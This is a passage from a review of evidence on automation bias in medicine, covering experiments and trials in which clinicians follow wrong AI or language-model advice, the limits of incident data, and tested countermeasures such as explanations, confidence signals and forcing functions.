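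In the closest test, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and a scan. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

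Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, 12.2 percentage points above working alone and 7.2 above the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the model's diagnosis about equally often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4% of cases) and with the plain format (30.6%). The benefit must have come from elsewhere, such as better answers from the model, which was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't.

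The ranked list did much worse. Radiologists agreed with its first diagnosis in 80.0% of the cases where that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. The list averaged 209 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189, so length alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Doctors who see a list of alternatives may assume that somebody has already considered the other possibilities, which would make them less inclined to do so themselves.

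However, the model's mistakes differed between formats. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, five with the plain format and four with step-by-step reasoning. If the additional mistakes came in harder cases, radiologists may have made the same errors unaided. When the researchers considered only cases in which the model was equally accurate in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer made a significant difference. Even the plain format was prose, averaging 63 words, so the experiment compared different amounts of explanation rather than fluent writing with a bare answer.

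Other evidence suggests that an LLM's explanations and citations can persuade people even when they are poor. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which LLM explanations made physicians agree more with a diagnosis, despite containing many errors. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations made people without medical expertise trust an LLM's answer more, even when the researchers had picked them at random. But doctors do reject reasoning that they can see is bad. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained invented facts, and in 49 of these they did not rank its final answer first. They also trusted some wrong answers and distrusted some right ones.

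A fairly simple experiment could test whether polished writing makes doctors more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Researchers could write up the same wrong diagnosis, with the same supporting facts, once in polished, confident prose and once as clumsy notes. Any difference in how often doctors accepted the two versions would be due to the writing. A third version with only the diagnosis would measure the effect of giving reasons at all. Repeating the experiment with correct diagnoses would show whether good writing helps doctors tell right diagnoses from wrong ones or just makes them more likely to accept both.

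### Which results apply to newer models?

The studies used models of very different ages, and only some of them measured how often doctors accepted wrong advice.

| Study | Model | Wrong advice followed | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | GPT-4o, with planted errors | Outcome was a score, not a rate | 14.0 points lower than with unaltered advice; no unaided group |
| Chanda and colleagues | Llama-4 Scout | 17 of 48 right answers abandoned (35.4%) | Accuracy up 11.8 points |
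| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Not the outcome measured | Better plans than with conventional resources |
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, 2023 version | Not tested | Accuracy up about 18 points |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning, 80.0% with a ranked list, when the explanation was also wrong | Up 12.2 points with step-by-step reasoning; no significant gain in the other formats |
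| Cusacovich and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 55.8% agreement when visible, 38.8% when hidden | Accuracy up 12.3 points |

GPT-5.4 is the most recent of these models, and it already has successors. GPT-5.6-Sol came first on every measure in Bokov and colleagues' comparison of written second opinions. Current models may therefore produce larger gains than those in the table, at least if doctors accept their better advice. They may not, since physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues left much of a strong model's good advice unused.

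Newer models should also be wrong less often, but we can't infer from that how doctors will respond to the remaining errors. With GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, CORA answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly. If the doctors had received wrong answers 7% of the time instead of 12.5%, and had otherwise behaved the same, the share of decisions spoiled would have fallen from 2.3% to about 1.3%. To cancel that improvement, they would have had to abandon right answers 63% of the time when given wrong ones, up from 35%. They might abandon them somewhat more often if the remaining errors were harder to spot. Accuracy on familiar questions can also overstate how well a model does on new ones. On open-ended questions from case reports published after its training, CORA with GPT-5 was right only 80.5% of the time, although the change of format makes the two figures hard to compare.

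The errors in the Pakistani trial depend less on the model, because the researchers planted them. A newer model with the same errors in its advice would present doctors with much the same problem. But doctors' trust in the advice may have changed, since experience could have made them either more careful or more relaxed.

The same product can give different advice over time. When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT their chest-pain case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended an urgent stress test instead of the emergency department. Most of the physicians in their experiment had initially made the same mistake, and this advice would have supported it.

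## Does automation bias harm patients in routine care?

Automation bias probably harms some patients in routine care, but nobody knows how many. Two large trials, one of breast screening in Sweden and one of primary care in Kenya, did not find that patients did worse when their clinicians had AI. But both trials compared average outcomes, which can stay the same or improve even when bad advice harms some patients, if good advice helps enough others.

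### Why experiments can't settle the question

The effect of advice on overall accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose that correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 8 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 60. If *w* is the share of advice that is wrong,

change in accuracy = (1 − w) × 8 − w × 60

If 30% of the advice is wrong, as in some of the mammography experiments, accuracy falls by 12.4 points. If 5% is wrong, accuracy rises by 4.6 points, although clinicians are just as easily misled. The gain and the loss cancel out when *w*, the share of advice that is wrong, is 8/68, or about 12%.

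Clinicians may check advice less when errors are rare, but in this example less checking could not turn the gain into a loss. With 5% of the advice wrong, each wrong answer would have to lower accuracy by 152 percentage points to cancel the benefit, and accuracy cannot fall by more than 100. The margin is much smaller for clinicians who gain little from correct advice. If correct advice adds only 2 points to their accuracy, the break-even error rate drops to about 3%, so a system that is wrong 5% of the time would make them less accurate overall.

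An average gain can also hide harm to one group. Suppose the system is wrong about 3% of the time for 900 patients and 23% of the time for another 100, which is still 5% overall. With the original effects (a gain of 8 points when the system is right and a loss of 60 when it is wrong), clinicians would make about 54 more correct decisions for the 900 patients than they would without the system, and about 8 fewer for the 100. A hospital that looked only at the total gain of 46 correct decisions per 1,000 patients would miss the harm to the smaller group.

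The hospital might not think to look for the group either. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* examined screening mammograms from 22,673 women, taken on machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. If the AI's accuracy depends on the machine, a woman's chance of a wrong result depends partly on which machine her clinic uses.

Experiments also differ from ordinary work in ways that could make automation bias look better or worse. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* points out that a test may understate the software's benefit because alert test readers miss fewer cancers on their own. But time pressure in a clinic may make wrong advice harder to resist, and participants in experiments seldom face it.

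A better score in an experiment also does not necessarily mean healthier patients. For *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians. Plans written with an AI system scored 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than unaided plans, but the score measures how fully a plan met requirements set by specialists. Wang and colleagues say that effects on patient care still need testing.

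Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, call AI a "documented" threat to clinicians' cognitive capacities. Their evidence for automation bias is two experiments, one on respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues and one on mammography by Dratsch and colleagues. Both are good evidence that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, but neither involved a patient who could be harmed.

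### What earlier mammography software did

Researchers had a similar argument about computer-aided detection, the older mammography software. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues expected the software to become increasingly important but acknowledged a debate about whether it worked in practice.

One reason for the disagreement may be that the software helped with some cancers and hindered with others. Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer* describes a study by Stephen Taplin and colleagues, in which 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms from ordinary screening with and without the software, six months apart. Overall, they found almost the same share of the cancers that appeared within a year, 62.0% with the software and 63.2% without it.

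The result changes when the cancers are separated by whether the software marked them. Radiologists found 82.7% of the marked cancers without the software and 83.1% with it, but the share of unmarked cancers they found fell from 37.4% to 30.1% when they used it. Taplin suggested that radiologists may have been deferring to the software instead of trusting their own interpretation.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, examined this problem in data from an earlier experiment. Fifty readers had each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them showing cancer, both with and without the software and in random order. The original researchers had found no significant effect. Povyakalo and colleagues counted a decision as aided if a reader caught a cancer only with the software, and as hindered if the reader caught it only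 without. The average effect on cancer detection is then

net effect = share of decisions aided − share of decisions hindered

A net effect of zero could mean that readers ignored the software, or that it aided 10% of their decisions and hindered another 10%.

The researchers then grouped the cancers by how many readers had missed them without the software, and the readers by how well they distinguished mammograms with cancer from healthy ones. With the software, the 44 less discriminating readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six most discriminating readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers with the software than without it. The software had failed to mark most of these difficult cancers, so the best readers seem to have lost some of their advantage on the cases where patients most needed it.

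This finding is small and rather fragile. The loss amounts to about 13 decisions by six readers, compared with a gain of about 32 by the other 44. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects appeared, which tends to exaggerate them. The six readers were classed as the best because of their unaided readings, so they might have done worse on a second set anyway. They found 40% of the difficult cancers unaided and about 26% with the software, while the less discriminating readers found 29% unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that regression to the mean mattered much, because readers' discriminating ability was not significantly related to how many cancers they caught. But the relationship came close to significance, and an exploratory analysis of six people can't rule out regression to the mean.

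*Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* shows a similar pattern. Thirteen residents found 63% of cancers alone and 68% with the software, while seven breast radiologists found 74% alone and 73% with it. Among the radiologists, the four with less experience did better than the other three without the software and worse than them with it. The study has the same weakness, because groups this small can easily swap ranks by chance.

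Even so, the argument about averages doesn't depend on which readers did worse. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues say that designers of such tools must balance benefits to some patients against harm to others. A trial that reports only the difference between two groups can't show how much harm there was.

### Breast screening with modern AI

The best evidence from routine care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

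*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate is a good measure here because, if the software overlooks a cancer and a reassured radiologist does too, the cancer may well be diagnosed in that interval.

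| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of those and interval cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily be chance, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more, although AusDoc's headline described it as an established reduction. Gommers and colleagues tested whether AI was no more than 20% worse, and it met that standard. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so even an 18% increase would mean about 17 additional interval cancers among some 53,000 women.

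The rise in the share of cancers found at screening doesn't show that radiologists overlooked fewer dangerous cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers, or about 76 more, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have been diagnosed in the next two years if screening had missed them, though finding them early may still have helped some of the women.

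MASAI could have detected a large overall increase in missed cancers, but not automation bias. A radiologist in the AI group might miss a cancer because a low AI score reassured her, because the cancer was too faint for anyone to see, or because no second radiologist checked the image. The reading workload fell by 44%, so most mammograms in the AI group must have had only one reader. The published comparison combines the effects of the software's advice and of removing the second reader.

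The result is also compatible with the experiment by Taib and colleagues, in which readers' detection of the cancers the software had missed fell by 32 percentage points. If software misses 10% of cancers, a 32-point drop in detecting them lowers overall detection by 3.2 points. Raising detection of the other 90% by only 3.6 points would offset that loss. AI could therefore improve a screening programme overall while making radiologists much more likely to overlook the cancers it misses.

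### What colonoscopy studies leave out

Colonoscopy studies are less useful for finding this kind of harm, because they usually count the growths doctors find. The Japanese and Norwegian studies of long-term AI use and the Polish study of deskilling all did this. If an endoscopist misses a polyp because the AI drew no box around it, the study only counts one fewer polyp for that examination, or none.

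A harmful system can look good in a comparison of detection rates. Suppose AI helps doctors find a small polyp in 10 more patients out of 100, but leads them to overlook a large one in one patient. The detection rate rises by up to 10 points, although the missed polyp may matter more than the 10 small ones. Researchers would have to examine the same patients again soon afterwards to find the missed polyp, or follow them for years to see who developed cancer.

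### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Some of the most direct evidence on language models comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and diagnose and prescribe independently. Penda added AI Consult to its electronic records. The tool sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns comments on the diagnosis and treatment.

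*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* cautions that these reductions may be inflated, because the error rate without AI was unusually high and the study counted diagnostic errors in a nonstandard way. The study measured errors, which do not always affect a patient's health.

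A later trial measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it. Staff phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit to ask about treatment failure, without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death.

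Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had AI and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread between clinics. One clinic supplied 585 patients without AI and 90 with it, while another supplied 24 without AI and 329 with it.

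The adjusted result corresponds to about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. As with mammography, this is a net figure, so AI might have prevented 5 failures and caused none, or prevented 12 and caused 7.

The trial was also far too small to detect the harm that automation bias might plausibly cause. Suppose wrong advice spoils 0.5% of decisions, and one in 20 of those leads to a treatment failure. The 0.5% figure is within the range that the earlier experiments would imply if 3% of advice were wrong. Wrong advice would then account for about one of the 102 failures in the AI group. But Penda had about 78,000 consultations every three months in 2024, so the same rates would mean about 20 patients harmed each quarter if officers used AI for everyone.

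Physicians who classified the failures did not see the AI's advice. Seeing it might have biased their judgement, but without it they could not say whether the advice had contributed to the failures. A separate review attributed none of the hospitalisations or deaths to the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. According to the trial's own discussion, however, the study could not detect rare severe harms or establish that care with AI was as safe as care without it.

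One secondary result might reflect omission errors. Officers with AI classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% for officers without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI had already identified some of these patients as having diabetes. But officers might also have stopped looking for a risk that the tool didn't flag, or the difference could be due to chance, since the researchers tested many outcomes. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so there was no sign that officers with AI hurried.

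In the trial's clinics, ignoring good advice was probably a more common problem than accepting bad advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had shown a red alert, its most serious warning. They rated the advice as at least mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, and the reviewers thought that 716 of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. At least 634 of those decisions concerned advice that the reviewers had rated mostly or entirely safe.

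### When clinicians followed harmful advice

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) used records from the same clinics and came closer to measuring automation bias directly. It studied an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, so the record contained the officer's note before the advice, the advice and the final note. Trained physicians reviewed all three for 1,469 visits between July and September 2024.

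They judged that the AI had made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), most often about medicines. In one case, an officer prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic on the AI's recommendation. The final notes reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits (58%), fully in 25 and partly in 42. By contrast, Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on helpful advice in only 22% of the cases where it could have reduced a risk in their first note. The tool fully or partly reduced such a risk in 118 visits.

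The two percentages measure different behaviours, so they do not show that clinicians were more than twice as willing to follow harmful advice as helpful advice. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the cases with major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the officer had already written down. An officer could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually required a change of plan. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, so ordinary reluctance to revise a plan could explain much of the gap.

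For the same reason, not all 67 visits are cases in which AI turned a good decision into a bad one. In some, the officer was wrong first and the AI did not flag the error. Using the AI could still have caused harm if the officer would have reconsidered without it, but the review had no comparison group without AI to test this. The severity of the errors is also uncertain, since one reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

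The reviewers may have missed other effects. Officers decided when to ask for advice, so they may have used the tool for their harder cases. An officer who expected help might also have written a less thorough first note, and the reviewers would then have credited the AI with fixing a problem it had partly caused.

### Why incident reports and claims reveal so little

Researchers cannot estimate the rate of automation bias from incident reports or malpractice claims, because most cases would never appear in either. Harmful advice reached the final note in 67 of the Kenyan visits, but follow-up found no patient harmed by the AI's advice. A system that recorded only injuries would therefore have missed all 67 visits.

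When automation bias harms a patient, it is hard to recognise as the cause. If a doctor agrees with a wrong risk score and sends a sick man home, the hospital sees a missed diagnosis, an error doctors also make without software. The final note may not mention the score. Even if a computer log contains it, investigators can't tell from the log whether the doctor would have made the same decision alone. Errors of omission, where a doctor misses a problem the software didn't flag, are even harder to trace because there may be no alert or recommendation to find.

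Asking a doctor whether the software influenced her may not give a reliable answer. If she never noticed the evidence against the advice, like many of the students in the space-capsule simulation, she couldn't report the influence. A doctor who did notice might be embarrassed to admit it. Another might exaggerate the software's influence to avoid blame, so the records could include false cases of automation bias and miss real ones.

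Malpractice claims are even more selective, because a patient must be harmed, suspect a mistake and think a lawsuit is worth the trouble. A lack of court cases about wrong AI advice would be weak evidence of safety, because a patient could blame the doctor's judgement without mentioning the software.

Even a complete list of harmful cases would not give a rate of harm. If a hospital knew of 50 patients harmed after a clinician accepted wrong advice, it would also need to know how often clinicians had received wrong advice. The harm rate would be 50% if there had been 100 wrong recommendations, but 0.5% if there had been 10,000. In the remaining cases, clinicians would have prevented harm or been lucky.

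Safety bodies have warned about the problem without measuring it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says that clinicians are becoming the "final filter" for AI output. It questions whether people can review that output effectively and consistently, partly because of automation bias and complacency. The agency draws on research into how people work with automation and gives no count of injured patients.

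Fournel and colleagues say that the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, did not mention automation bias or deskilling in guidance it issued in January 2025. If nobody asks developers or hospitals to look for automation bias, the absence of recorded cases is unsurprising.

### The records that would reveal it

To identify decisions that AI made worse, a hospital would need to record the clinician's first judgement, the advice, the final decision and what happened to the patient. The patient's outcome helps to establish which judgements were right, and the order of the first three helps to distinguish the possible effects of the advice:

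| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The advice made the decision worse |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician resisted wrong advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The advice may have prevented a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician did not use good advice |

The record of advice must include cases in which the software flagged nothing, or the data will not show omission errors. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of visits that seemed to go well. If they examined only patients who came to harm, they would miss clinicians who resisted wrong advice and patients who recovered despite a bad decision.

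These records would still not show what the clinician would have done without the software. The hospital would need to withhold the advice in randomly chosen cases to find that out. If clinicians learned whether they would get advice only after recording their first judgement, the cases without it would show how often they corrected their own mistakes on a second look. A separate group that never expected advice would show whether expecting it had made the first judgement less careful.

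The patient's outcome can take the longest to obtain. A wrong antibiotic may cause harm within days, while an overlooked cancer may take two years to appear. In breast screening, researchers could identify the interval cancers that the software had scored as low-risk, mix the original mammograms with many healthy ones, and have them read by radiologists who didn't know the scores or outcomes. If these radiologists regularly found a cancer that the first radiologist had missed while using AI, automation bias would be a plausible explanation, though an ordinary lapse would also be possible.

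Between them, the two Kenyan studies had most of the necessary data. The review had the notes from before and after the advice, and the trial had a randomised comparison and follow-up calls. But the trial's version of AI Consult commented automatically while officers were still writing, so it could influence a note before the officer had formed a complete first judgement. Penda could capture some of that judgement by saving each draft just before the software's first comment.

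## What has been tried to reduce automation bias, and what worked?

Some measures make people better at rejecting wrong advice, but researchers have tested few of them on clinicians, and most have drawbacks. In the most encouraging trial, doctors who saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy and a colour-coded warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw its recommendations alone. Explanations, which regulators have called for, did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

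### Why distrust is not enough

To judge a measure, researchers need to know whether clinicians reject more wrong advice, whether they still accept right advice, and how much time or effort the measure adds. Chanda and colleagues measured acceptance and rejection separately in their study of dermatology doctors, using a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

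relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Ideally, both would be 100%. The doctors' relative AI reliance was 64.3% and their relative self-reliance was 64.6%.

After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors in this study corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. If they had ignored the AI completely, their self-reliance would have been 100%, but their accuracy would have been 70.8% instead of 82.6%. A hospital that counted only commission errors would think it had solved the problem. A measure that prevented half of the harmful changes would improve accuracy only if it prevented fewer than 12 of the 110 helpful ones, or about 10%.

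General warnings about AI are unlikely to make clinicians doubt only its wrong answers. Strong and colleagues review studies in which clinicians dismissed alerts or were reluctant to use AI at all. In some, clinicians' trust fell sharply after they saw an error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. A clinician who suspects every answer also has to spend time checking them all.

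### Explanations and citations

Developers add explanations so that clinicians can see when a system reached its answer for a bad reason. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 226 of the 457 clinicians saw the model's predictions with explanations. The explanations were heatmaps on the chest X-ray, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or older as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, so in principle a clinician could have noticed the problem.

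| Model | Change in accuracy with prediction alone | Change with prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, but this difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the heatmaps may have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss or none of it.

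A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not how the model interpreted them. To catch the error, a clinician had to realise that the highlighted area showed thin bones, that thin bones are a sign of age, and that the model was treating age as evidence of pneumonia. The ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a highlighted rib can look like highlighted lung. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that a model could be biased in this way, so they had little reason to suspect it.

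Heatmaps did better in the mammography study by Pesapane's team, roughly halving the rate at which radiologists followed altered recommendations. Radiologists can judge the highlighted tissue for themselves, which may be easier than working out that a model has confused age with disease. But the study had only six radiologists, and the heatmap condition always came last.

Explanations have added little in other studies, even when the AI itself helped. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from the heatmap was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, each of 121 participants saw figures on the AI's performance, the features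 behind its advice or similar examples. All three groups identified between 60% and 62% of the infected patients, so explaining a particular answer helped no more than giving general figures on the AI's performance.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase trust but may lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the quality of the explanation made only a modest difference. When GPT-4's top-ranked diagnosis was wrong but the accompanying explanation was correct, radiologists still agreed with the diagnosis in 63.3% of cases.

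Citations are more useful in one respect, because a doctor can compare the cited passage with the answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters thought that a cited passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Support was therefore a useful clue, but doctors who relied on it could miss correct advice. When the AI was right but they saw no support, they left 33 of their 50 mistakes uncorrected.

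*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. An explanation that makes an error quicker to find should therefore help more than one that only makes the answer sound reasonable. A drug interaction alert, for example, might show the two medicines and the relevant line from the drug reference. Neither kind of explanation helps much with omission errors, because the system can't explain a problem it didn't detect.

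### A reminder and a traffic light

Qazi and colleagues tried warning doctors about particular recommendations. In a 2026 trial, they randomly assigned 72 doctors, all with training in AI, to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a "nudge", a design feature meant to steer behaviour without restricting it. Each doctor evaluated six written cases and could choose whether to consult the recommendations. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

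According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues required at least 10 hours of training in prompting a language model and evaluating its output. They planned a supervised session of about 75 minutes, with the cases in random order. They prepared the recommendations in advance so that skill at prompting couldn't affect what a doctor saw.

Doctors in the nudge group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets at the top of the panel, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below that, each recommendation had a numerical rating and a coloured signal. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) had rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the colour:

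- Red meant that average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and even then the panel kept a standard safety warning.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% would average 80% and turn the signal red.

Reviewers who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The nudge group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is good evidence that a change to the screen can help doctors who have already had training. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the interval includes effects too small to matter much.

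The score covers all six cases, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting right advice. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, doctors scored about 15 points higher on each. But some of it could have come from doctors who saw a reassuring signal and accepted good advice they would otherwise have doubted. The trial also can't show whether the reminder or the coloured signals caused the gain. Two more groups, each given only one of them, would have helped to separate their effects.

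The signals may work less well on a ward. The researchers had inserted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice it might never have given, and a model may be much worse at spotting its own mistakes. Three models trained on similar material may also make the same mistakes, and using several models protects against one model's misplaced confidence only if the others don't share it.

Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, which also made a red signal unusually reliable. If a red signal appeared on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones, 89% of the red signals in such a trial would be correct warnings. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, 1,000 of them would produce 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so only 30% of red signals would be correct, and doctors might learn to ignore them. The other 865 recommendations would contain 10 errors, which doctors would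 probably miss if they relaxed whenever the signal wasn't red.

### When the system gives no advice

A system could also withhold its advice when its confidence is low. Whether this helps depends on how often the withheld advice would have been wrong. Suppose again that right advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 8 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 60. If the system has low confidence about 100 patients and would be wrong about 30 of them, showing the advice would add about 6 correct decisions and lose 18, so withholding it would result in about 12 more correct decisions. If the system would be wrong about only 5 of the 100, withholding its advice would result in about 5 fewer.

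The clinician would then work alone on many of the hardest cases. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of AI for examining the gullet, found that doctors were less confident in cases where wrong AI guidance had led them to wrongly change their decisions. The AI often had difficulty with the same cases. This suggests that an uncertainty signal would appear where it was needed, but that neither the doctor nor the AI would have a reliable answer in those cases. The study proposes showing the AI's confidence but didn't test this.

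Withholding advice could also increase omission errors. If a blank screen can mean either "nothing found" or "not assessed", a doctor may take it as reassurance. The software would have to show clearly that it had not assessed the patient. Even then, the remaining errors would be in high-confidence advice, which doctors might trust more because they knew the software withheld advice when its confidence was low.

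### Making people think before they agree

Explanations and warnings only work if people pay attention to them. Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt a quick decision and make a person think, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for three of the 12 scored meals in each block.

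Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some of them also saw a message when the AI was uncertain. Others used forcing designs, which made them click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. A comparison group had no AI.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing function |
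|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Correct over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing functions made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but on meals where the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that on the other meals, participants were right about 72% of the time when they saw the suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing function. This small loss on three quarters of the meals cancelled most of the gain on the rest. If the AI had been wrong less often, the same two effects would have lowered overall accuracy.

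The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first works better than waiting. The uncertainty message also did not do significantly better than an explanation alone. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to choose a design by user preference.

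Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing functions helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than other participants on the full task. When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised that group's rate of fully correct answers from 2% to 11%, while the others did not improve significantly. But both groups became much better at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the difference may lie in the harder second step.

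Doctors know far more about medicine than these participants knew about carbohydrates, so the effect sizes probably won't carry over to them. A compulsory 30-second wait would still add 10 minutes to a day with 20 patients, or 50 minutes to a day of reading 100 mammograms. It would make more sense to use the wait only when the doctor and the system disagree, or when a mistake would be especially dangerous.

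### Whose opinion should come first?

A doctor who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's answer can't simply copy that answer. She has also had to examine the evidence, which gives her something to compare with the advice. But she may reject a good correction because of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever came first. A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on that instead.

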